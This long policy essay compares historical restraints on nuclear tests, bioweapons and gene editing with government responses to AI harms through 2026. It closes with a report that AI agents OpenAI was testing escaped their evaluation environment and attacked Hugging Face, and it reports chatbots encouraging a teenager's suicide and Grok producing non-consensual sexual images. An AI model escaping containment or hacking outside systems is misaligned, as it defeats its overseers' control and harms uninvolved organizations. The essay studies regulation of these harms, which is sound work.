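In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They agreed on the test ban nine months later, after years of failed talks. Perhaps the scare over Cuba led to the treaty, and the sick fishermen had little influence on it.

The timing fits this explanation well. Nikita Khrushchev rejected a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests when Dwight Eisenhower proposed one in 1959, and again when Kennedy and the British prime minister proposed one in 1961. The Soviet Union also rejected a draft treaty for such a ban in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted the idea, and negotiators finished the text in under two weeks. Other circumstances had also changed, however. The United States and the Soviet Union had both completed large series of tests, and the Soviet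 Union had fallen out with China.

The treaty's exemption for underground explosions makes sense mainly if the ban was a response to fallout. The Cuban missile crisis explains the treaty's content poorly, because leaders who wanted to avoid another such crisis would have worked on missiles or on communication, as they did when they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow in June 1963. In Kingdon's terms, the crisis opened a policy window for a proposal that came from concern about fallout.

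This only partly supports the scrutiny hypothesis. Between rivals, a visible small-scale harm was enough to produce protests, a temporary moratorium and a workable draft. The two states adopted a binding rule only after they had nearly suffered the larger catastrophe, and that rule still addressed the smaller danger.

### Dead sheep and a secret weapons program

On March 13, 1968, a jet sprayed the nerve agent VX over Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, and some of it drifted beyond the range. Sheep began to die in a nearby valley. *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026) reports that roughly 6,400 died and another 600 were too badly injured to save. Dugway officials denied for a week that they had been testing chemical weapons, until Senator Frank Moss of Utah made the test public.

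In November 1969, 20 months after the accident, Congress restricted open-air testing and transport of chemical weapons. A few days later Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether and limited American work on them to defense. He promised only that the United States would not use lethal chemical weapons first, and the Army kept its chemical stockpile.

The historian Ed Regis suggested that the nerve gas accident that killed sheep at Dugway influenced Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker objects that if the accident had driven the decision, Nixon would presumably have given up nerve gas. Tucker finds it more plausible that American planners feared hostile poorer countries would acquire germ weapons as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb. A state with thousands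 of nuclear warheads gained little from biological weapons and had much to lose if everyone else obtained them. The accident did help bring the subject into public debate, so it may have hastened a decision that made strategic sense.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans developing and possessing biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret program, part of it inside an organization that posed as a civilian drug developer and employed tens of thousands of people. Chemical weapons took much longer to ban. The United States resumed producing them in 1987, and the treaty that banned them, which did provide for inspections, came into force only in 1997.

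In April 1979 an accident at a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. The National Interest's *Forget Coronavirus for a Sec* reports 64 deaths among at least 99 people infected, and says a senior official in the program later heard that about 105 people had died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accidental release, but they had no right to inspect the site.

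The official story held for more than a decade, and even some Western scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led investigations in Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. Photographs in the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* show his team interviewing a local family and meeting cemetery caretakers to map the victims' graves. The team's results, published in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility, and that farm animals had died further along the same line. The line matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

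The Sverdlovsk leak was a true warning shot because it was small but revealed weapons that could have killed far more people. It led to no new restraint because the Soviet state controlled the evidence and had already promised not to have the weapons. American officials saw the leak mainly as evidence that a rival was cheating, which is a reason to compete harder or to trust treaties less.

The chain from harm to regulation breaks at attribution here, because a state can hide a military accident. An incident channel such as the one the United States announced with China in September 2026 would help only if the state that had the accident chose to use it.

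### A research pause that nobody had died for

In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out anthrax samples without making sure the bacteria were dead. About 75 employees may have been exposed. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a government storeroom in Maryland, and the agency admitted that it had shipped a mild flu sample contaminated with a deadly strain of bird flu. None of these incidents made anyone ill.

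That October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or deadly. It asked researchers who already had such funding to pause their work voluntarily.

The accidents mattered because scientists had been arguing since 2011 about gain-of-function experiments in the Netherlands and Wisconsin that enabled bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. The accidents had not involved such experiments, but if the government's best laboratories could mislay smallpox, a virus engineered to spread could also escape. This is the signal value that Slovic described, and the government's response addressed the larger danger rather than the incidents. Of the cases in this group, this one best fits the scrutiny hypothesis, though the response affected only a small number of projects.

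The pause ended in December 2017, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to accept proposals again under a new review system. Only a handful of projects went through it in its first years. Supporters of the research argued that it would help the world prepare for natural pandemics, and there is little sign that the pause ended because of fear of a foreign rival.

COVID-19 reopened the question of whether to restrict gain-of-function research. Many Americans suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and intelligence agencies still disagree about its origin. The Biden administration wrote a stricter policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House ordered on May 5 that the policy be replaced within 120 days and that federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research end immediately. These actions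 show what a government in a technological race will restrain, but they are not evidence about small-scale harms, since the pandemic killed millions of people.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared on July 28, 2026, almost 11 months late. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that either seeks any of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Proposals that might fall under the ban go to an independent review body. A scientist who fails to recognize and report forbidden work can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years.

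Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of such experiments, welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and points out that it would bar the bird flu work that started the dispute. Infection Control Today (2026) quotes an objection that existing safeguards work and that a new committee needs to fill a specific gap. The policy's definition of dangerous research also leaves much to judgment. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined criteria instead.

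The ban covers only federal money, so a laboratory with only private funding may continue the research. The policy encourages privately funded laboratories to follow similar procedures and acknowledges that stopping all such research would require legislation. It also mostly exempts purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a "country of concern" or a person or institution of concern there. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will monitor AI in this field but has not banned its use in hazardous projects.

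Rivalry also shaped the policy. The White House order behind it, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), aims both to prevent catastrophes and to drive "global leadership in biotechnology". It stops dangerous experiments at home and cuts off American funding for all life-science research in countries of concern. Restraint was easier to combine with competition because few people believe that a country gets ahead in biotechnology by making viruses deadlier.

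According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged as potentially dangerous will stay paused until NIH issues detailed requirements. NIH has also proposed replacing the guidelines that grew out of the Asilomar meeting with new biosafety rules that would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

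### China after He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Neither girl is known to have fallen ill because of the procedure. It harmed them by exposing them, and any children they have, to risks that nobody understood, for a benefit they could have had by other means.

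China was then one of the leaders in gene editing. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) lists the first gene-edited monkeys in 2014, the first edited human embryos in 2015 and, in 2016, the first trial in a patient of cells edited with CRISPR, the main gene-editing tool. A 2003 Chinese guideline already forbade what He did but set no penalty. Scientists also had reasons to hurry. Scientific American reports that four Chinese bioethicists blamed a culture of *jigong jinli*, the pursuit of quick success and short-term gain.

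China's courts and legislators acted fairly quickly. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, according to *Human genome editing*. It had to convict him of practicing medicine without a license because no specific crime existed. Legislators then made it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo in a person or an animal, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?*. The law took effect on March 1, 2021, 27 months after the announcement.

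China punished one of its own scientists and criminalized part of the research in a field where it was competing hard. But it gave up very little, because there was no market for edited babies and nobody was going to overtake China by producing them. Zou and colleagues note that a 2020 survey of 96 countries found none that allowed the practice and 70 with policies against it. The scandal had also embarrassed Chinese science abroad, so a strict law probably helped the country's standing.

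Meanwhile China kept promoting the profitable part of the field, which edits patients' cells without affecting their descendants. In September 2025 its State Council issued Order 818, which regulates clinical research on new biomedical technologies and their use in patients, and took effect in May 2026. Article 4 commits the state to encouraging these technologies, and Article 9 forbids clinical research on those that the law prohibits or that raise major ethical problems. Morgan Lewis' *China's Order 818* (2026) explains that some advanced therapies can now reach the market without the usual drug registration. Sun Yat-sen University's *China's New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game* praises the order for combining "red lines" with "green lights" such as a 20-working-day limit for approvals.

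The prohibition may also soften. Ethical guidelines from July 2024 describe any clinical research on heritable editing as irresponsible at present, but set out conditions under which it could begin. Zou and colleagues think the guidelines are more supportive of innovation in tone than earlier policies. Supervision has also been incomplete. Times Higher Education's *China ‘must close gene editing loopholes’* reported a warning that revised rules did not cover research funded by industry, philanthropists or crowdfunding. Order 818 appears to close much of that gap for trials on people, since it applies to any organization or individual.

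### How close these cases are to AI

A rule between rival states depends on whether they can check each other's compliance and on what each loses by complying. The table shows both factors for the main restraints.

| What governments restrained | Time after the harm | Could rivals check? | Military value given up | Commercial value given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests above ground | 9 years | Yes, from a distance | Little, with underground tests available | None |
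| Biological weapons (US) | 20 months | No | Little, for a nuclear power | None |
| Federal money for risky virus research (US, 2014) | 4 months | Partly, through grant records | Little | Little |
| Births from edited embryos (China) | 27 months | Partly | None | None yet |

Limits on AI would be harder to verify than a ban on nuclear tests but easier than a ban on germ weapons made in hidden laboratories. Training the most capable models takes large data centers, which satellites can see, and advanced chips from a few manufacturers. But an observer can't tell from outside whether a data center is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, or whether its owner has skipped a safety test. A finished model is also hard to track, because it is a file that someone can copy.

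One proposal for closing this gap, from Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), is that AI chips could periodically store a small record of the model they are working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check the records against the developer's account of how it trained the model. The system would have to resist tampering by a state, and rivals would have to let inspectors in. In 1963 the superpowers could not agree on a few visits a year to investigate suspicious tremors. A rule on the size of training runs would be easier to check than a rule on how carefully a developer works, but it would weaken as researchers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power.

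AI differs from these cases most in what a state would have to give up. The superpowers could abandon atmospheric tests because they had underground ones, and the United States could abandon germ weapons because it had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union, which judged the value of germ weapons differently, signed the convention but violated it. If governments come to see the most capable AI as decisive for intelligence, cyberattack and weapons design, they will have no such substitute for it, and restraining it would be more like giving up nuclear weapons than moving nuclear tests underground.

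The precedents are more encouraging, though, for the many uses of AI that do have substitutes. After an accident, rival states could plausibly agree not to release agents that attack computers on the open internet, since each could keep developing them in isolated networks. They could also require developers to keep their most capable models off the market. Such rules would protect the public from the harm it had seen. But like moving nuclear tests underground, they would let developers continue to build and use the dangerous systems where outsiders couldn't watch them. The rules would help if the main danger came from the public's access to AI, but much less if it came from a system that escapes its developer.

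AI's commercial value makes it even harder to restrain. Atmospheric nuclear tests and weaponized anthrax were not commercial products, and the scientists who lost grants in 2014 had no large industry behind them. Leaded gasoline and tobacco had commercial defenders but no military ones, and nuclear testing had military defenders but no commercial ones. Frontier AI has both, and each group can use the other's arguments, as when a company opposes a safety rule in the name of national security.

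The Chinese gene-editing laws are the closest match on this point, because the practice they restricted belonged to a field with a growing market. The government restricted only the part that made no money. Legislators could copy that approach with AI only if the dangerous work could be separated from the profitable work. That may be possible for some hazards, such as help with making pathogens, which few customers would miss. It is harder for systems that plan and act over long periods without supervision, because companies are trying to sell the same ability that makes people worry about losing control.

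## AI harms to the public and the rules that followed, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, governments have responded to most AI harms by restricting the use that hurt someone, sometimes within weeks, without restricting the underlying models. Chinese legislators treated gene editing similarly when they outlawed births from edited embryos but continued to promote other gene editing. Attempts to regulate AI more generally in those years met with vetoes, postponements and a federal campaign against state laws.

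### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that opened in 2020, records events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that gathers news stories automatically, and its counts are much higher.

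Both depend on news coverage. Journalists favor famous companies, new kinds of failure and victims who are willing to speak, and the archive's editors work mostly with stories in English. A lending program that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants may never appear. Totals can also rise because more people use AI or more reporters look for its failures, even if no system has become more dangerous. One entry can represent a single death or millions of abusive images, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the damage.

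The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in US states in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A comparison of laws with incidents, like the one for coal mining disasters, would mean little here because many of these laws don't respond to a particular incident and many incidents repeat the same harm.

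Some well-documented harms have led to no general rule. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched his license photo to a surveillance video. The city agreed to restrict its police's use of the technology in a 2024 settlement, but Congress has passed no law on police use of facial recognition. The four kinds of harm below did lead to rules, so readers can use them to see how governments respond to AI harms, but not to estimate how often they do.

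### Driverless cars

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car running the company's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but not require them, investigated the crash. According to the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had also set the system not to brake in an emergency. The company relied on the employee in the driver's seat to brake, but she was looking at her phone.

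The board named the employee's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's "insufficient oversight" as contributing factors. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that state officials had collected no safety information from the companies testing there. Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the fatal crash. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment.

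Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor barred Uber from testing, but the order applied only to Uber. The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, to require a safety report from anyone testing an automated driving system on public roads. NHTSA left these reports voluntary. In June 2021, 39 months after Herzberg's death, it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

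California already required permits, so it could act much faster. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that Cruise failed to disclose the full details to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

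The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the injury. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites rules that allow suspension when vehicles are "not safe for the public's operation" or when a manufacturer has misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days. In December 2024 General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business, blaming the cost of expansion and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". The suspension contributed to Cruise's closure but doesn't fully explain it. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand.

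Federal policy has since moved towards faster deployment. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced work on a first national performance standard for driverless cars. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the same package made exemptions from existing rules easier to get and let one company, Zoox, deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. Three weeks earlier, the agency had warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers.

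NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a balanced approach and said it would ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world" in the technology, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for a voluntary pilot program that would override state laws, but he also wanted mandatory safety management systems.

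### A cloned voice in New Hampshire

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the call, later said he had wanted to show how dangerous AI could be in politics.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded 18 days later. A 1991 law already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC ruled that these restrictions "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices". Callers who use a cloned voice now generally need the recipient's consent in advance. The commission could move quickly because it was interpreting an existing law and had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November. In Kingdon's theory, an event needs this kind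 of prepared proposal.

The ruling applies to people who make calls, not to companies that sell voice-cloning software, and it does not cover fake voices in online videos. It also played little part in Kramer's punishment. The FCC fined him $6 million for falsifying the number the calls appeared to come from, an offense that has nothing to do with AI. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

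### Intimate deepfakes

In October 2023 a boy at a Texas high school used AI to make nude pictures of several classmates, including 14-year-old Elliston Berry, and spread the pictures on social media. Her family took the matter to Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. Congress passed it almost unanimously, and Donald Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, nineteen months after the pictures appeared.

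The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including AI-made ones, which it calls "digital forgeries". Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and had a year to prepare for this duty. The act does not ban building or offering programs that make these images.

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the chatbot contributed to millions of sexually explicit images of people who had not consented, including minors. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and X restricted the feature in January 2026. Under the American law, a user who published such an image could be prosecuted, but X had no duty to remove it until May.

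After the Grok images, European legislators added a ban on such tools to the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, told Entrevue that "instead of reprimanding platforms, we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it."

The European ban on these systems has applied since December 2, 2026, about 11 months after the Grok images. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the text in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, the ban forbids selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material.

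The ban applies to general image generators even if they have other uses. Providers must include adequate technical safeguards, such as systems that detect abuse, according to Kitson (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, who justified the ban by calling these images "a form of gender-based violence, mainly targeting women and girls".

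It is too early to know how well the ban works. The Commission is still taking comments on its draft guidelines, and services based outside Europe may ignore the rule. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue, expects the ban to at least make large companies think harder about preventing abuse.

### Companion chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a romantic character on Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented personalities. The case became widely known that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His father told a Senate committee that ChatGPT had begun as a homework helper and become "a suicide coach" (CBN News, *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching*).

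In court, OpenAI blamed Raine's death partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, much as carmakers once blamed drivers. This defense had little effect on legislators, perhaps because Raine's parents could show them the conversations. A chat log can't prove that a chatbot caused a suicide, but it makes it easier to link the chatbot to a death than it was to link cigarettes to one smoker's cancer.

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit their effects on children. The orders did not require the companies to change their products. Even in this inquiry into child safety, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, raised competitiveness, saying the country should consider the effects on children while also ensuring that it "maintains its role as a global leader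 in this new and exciting industry".

Two states had binding rules by the start of 2026. New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*.

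California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar law, SB 243, on October 13, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which could include a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from minors. People injured by a violation can sue the operator. Newsom cited "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech".

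On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms. He objected that the bill could lead to a "total ban on the use of these products by minors". He based this veto on children's access to the technology, not on competition with other states or countries.

New York went much further on October 28, 2026, with a law that bars chatbots from offering minors 12 categories of features. A chatbot may not claim to be human or to have a personal relationship with a minor, flatter the minor, or use what it learned about the minor's health in an earlier session. The law takes effect in January 2027 and covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots* reports that operators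 such as OpenAI will have to verify users' ages. A local industry group called the wording vague.

China's rules on humanlike AI services have applied since July 15, 2026. The government's December 2025 draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a human take over when a user talked of suicide. No particular death seems to have prompted the rules, so there is no delay between harm and regulation to measure. The rules do appear to have changed products. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the country's largest AI developers, would disable humanlike custom agents. This counts somewhat against the incentives hypothesis, though AI companions contribute little to China's competition with the United States.

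Congress has passed no law on chatbots. On June 29, 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 for the KIDS Act, which would require parental controls for chatbots. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), leading senators of both parties opposed the bill because they wanted a stricter "duty of care" for platforms. A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* notes that several senators call the House package "toothless".

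### How long the rules took and how far they reach

The table measures each delay from the harm to the signing of the law or order, except for the European ban, where it measures to the day the ban began to apply.

| Harm | Rule | Delay | Who must obey | Does it reach frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Tempe, March 2018 | Federal crash-reporting order | 39 months | Companies with automated cars | No |
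| Cruise injury, October 2023 | Suspension of permits | 22 days | Cruise | No |
| Biden robocall, January 2024 | FCC ruling | 18 days | Callers | No |
| Texas school deepfakes, October 2023 | Take It Down Act | 19 months | Publishers of images, platforms | No |
| Grok images, from December 2025 | EU ban | 11 months | Providers and users of AI systems | Yes, for one kind of output |
| Setzer's death, February 2024 | California's SB 243 | 19 months (12 from the lawsuit) | Operators of companion chatbots | Only when used as companions |
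| Setzer's death, February 2024 | New York's second chatbot law | 32 months | Operators of most chatbots | Only in use by minors |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the FCC already had the necessary powers and acted in about three weeks. NHTSA also had the powers it needed but took 39 months to order crash reports, so having them does not guarantee a quick response. Legislatures took about one to three years, which is slow for a technology that changes every few months but fast compared with the 67 years Congress took to set safety standards for cars. Most of the harms involved identifiable victims, often children. Apart from the suspension of Cruise's permits, none of the rules stopped a large company from selling its main product. Judging by these cases, the link from attribution to binding rules is stronger for AI than the history of cars or tobacco would suggest.

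These rules are much less suited to larger dangers. None of them would stop a company from training a model that can break into computer networks, or require it to test for that ability. They may help indirectly, because a provider that has to detect abusive image requests needs staff and software that could also detect other misuse, and because the EU's AI Office, which helps to enforce the ban, also supervises the most capable models. But a developer could comply with every rule in the table and still lose control of its system.

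### General rules in California and Colorado

Rules aimed at larger dangers have been harder to enact. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut their models down completely. The state could have sued them over harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

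Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size and ignored how people used them, which could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology". He also worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". Only the second objection is economic, and he mentioned no foreign rival. He agreed with the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

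Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill by the same author. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and leave employees free to report dangers. It omits the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and special liability. Newsom praised it for protecting the public while "ensuring that the growing AI industry continues to thrive". New York and Illinois have since passed frontier safety laws.

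These laws address the larger danger better than anything in the table, but no small-scale harm prompted SB 1047 or SB 53. Their supporters argued from what AI might do later. They are therefore evidence that governments can act on AI early, but only weak evidence for the scrutiny hypothesis, which is about what governments do after damage. Their requirements are also light, since a developer that has to publish a safety plan can still follow a bad one.

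Broader laws can lose force quickly, as Colorado's did. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said he was concerned about its impact on "an industry that is fueling critical technological advancements". The legislature postponed the start date, and both xAI (the developer of Grok) and the US Justice Department sued over the law.

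On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement built around notices to consumers, and the original law never took effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC, a privacy group, as saying that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

### Europe's postponement

The law that banned the nudification tools also delayed a large part of the EU's AI Act. Companies that supply AI for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing were due to meet strict requirements on data, testing and human oversight from August 2026. They now have until December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the deadline moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

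The Commission gave two reasons. The first was that the bodies writing the technical standards were late, so companies could not tell exactly what compliance would require. The second was competitiveness. When Virkkunen presented the proposal in November 2025, she said that European companies were "often held back by layers of rigid rules". A year later, her reasons for the nudification ban were entirely about the victims.

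The standards were late, which gave the Commission a reason for the postponement besides pressure from industry. But it chose to relax the deadline when European leaders were worried about falling behind the United States and China, and the delay of 12 to 16 months leaves time for new arguments for a further delay. The postponement did not change the AI Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. These duties matter more than the postponed ones for the dangers that most worry the concerned forecasters.

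### Washington's campaign against state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Concern about child safety was a major reason the moratorium failed. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, withdrew from a compromise the night before the vote, saying that until Congress had passed its own protections "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". Harms to children had not led to a federal law on AI models, but they helped preserve the states' power to pass their own laws. Cruz, who sponsored the Take It Down Act, was also a leading supporter of the moratorium. He could easily defend both because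 a law against deepfakes does not slow AI development.

The Trump administration then tried to get much of the same result without Congress. An executive order of December 11, 2025, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The administration's stated reason was the race with foreign adversaries: "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." It also objected to conflicting state rules and to laws that, in its view, forced ideological bias into AI systems.

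In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. None of these measures is a statute, and EPIC disputes that a president or agency can cancel state laws.

They can still discourage legislators. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, Republican Doug Fiefia's bill to require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. The bill evidently did not ruin him politically,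 though voters may have had other reasons to support him.

Federal proposals have mostly left alone the rules that followed visible harms. The executive order exempted child-safety laws from the national standard it asked Congress to pass. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, 2026. It would also leave protections for minors in place, but its original text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas that bear most directly on a loss of control.

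The act would replace those state rules with federal ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that frontier developers would have to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". If the act became law and the government used this power, that would be the kind of heavy regulation the scrutiny hypothesis predicts. Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft in June, before that summer's break-ins by AI agents increased the pressure on Congress.

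Prospects for a federal law improved in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, though the question combined two very different complaints. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on December 2 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

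Any bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In September he had dismissed calls for regulation and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). After the election he told an interviewer "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, as The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes another of his claims from the same interview in its title, but China's rules on humanlike chatbots had by then been in force for almost four months.

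## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 and the official response

In 2026, AI developers' own agents entered the computers of organizations that had no part in the developers' tests. Nobody is known to have been physically harmed, but the agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them, a small version of what the concerned forecasters fear most. The intrusions are closer to a direct test of the two hypotheses than any earlier AI harm.

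### What the agents did

From July 11 to 13, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models. OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). So OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but not to attack a real company.

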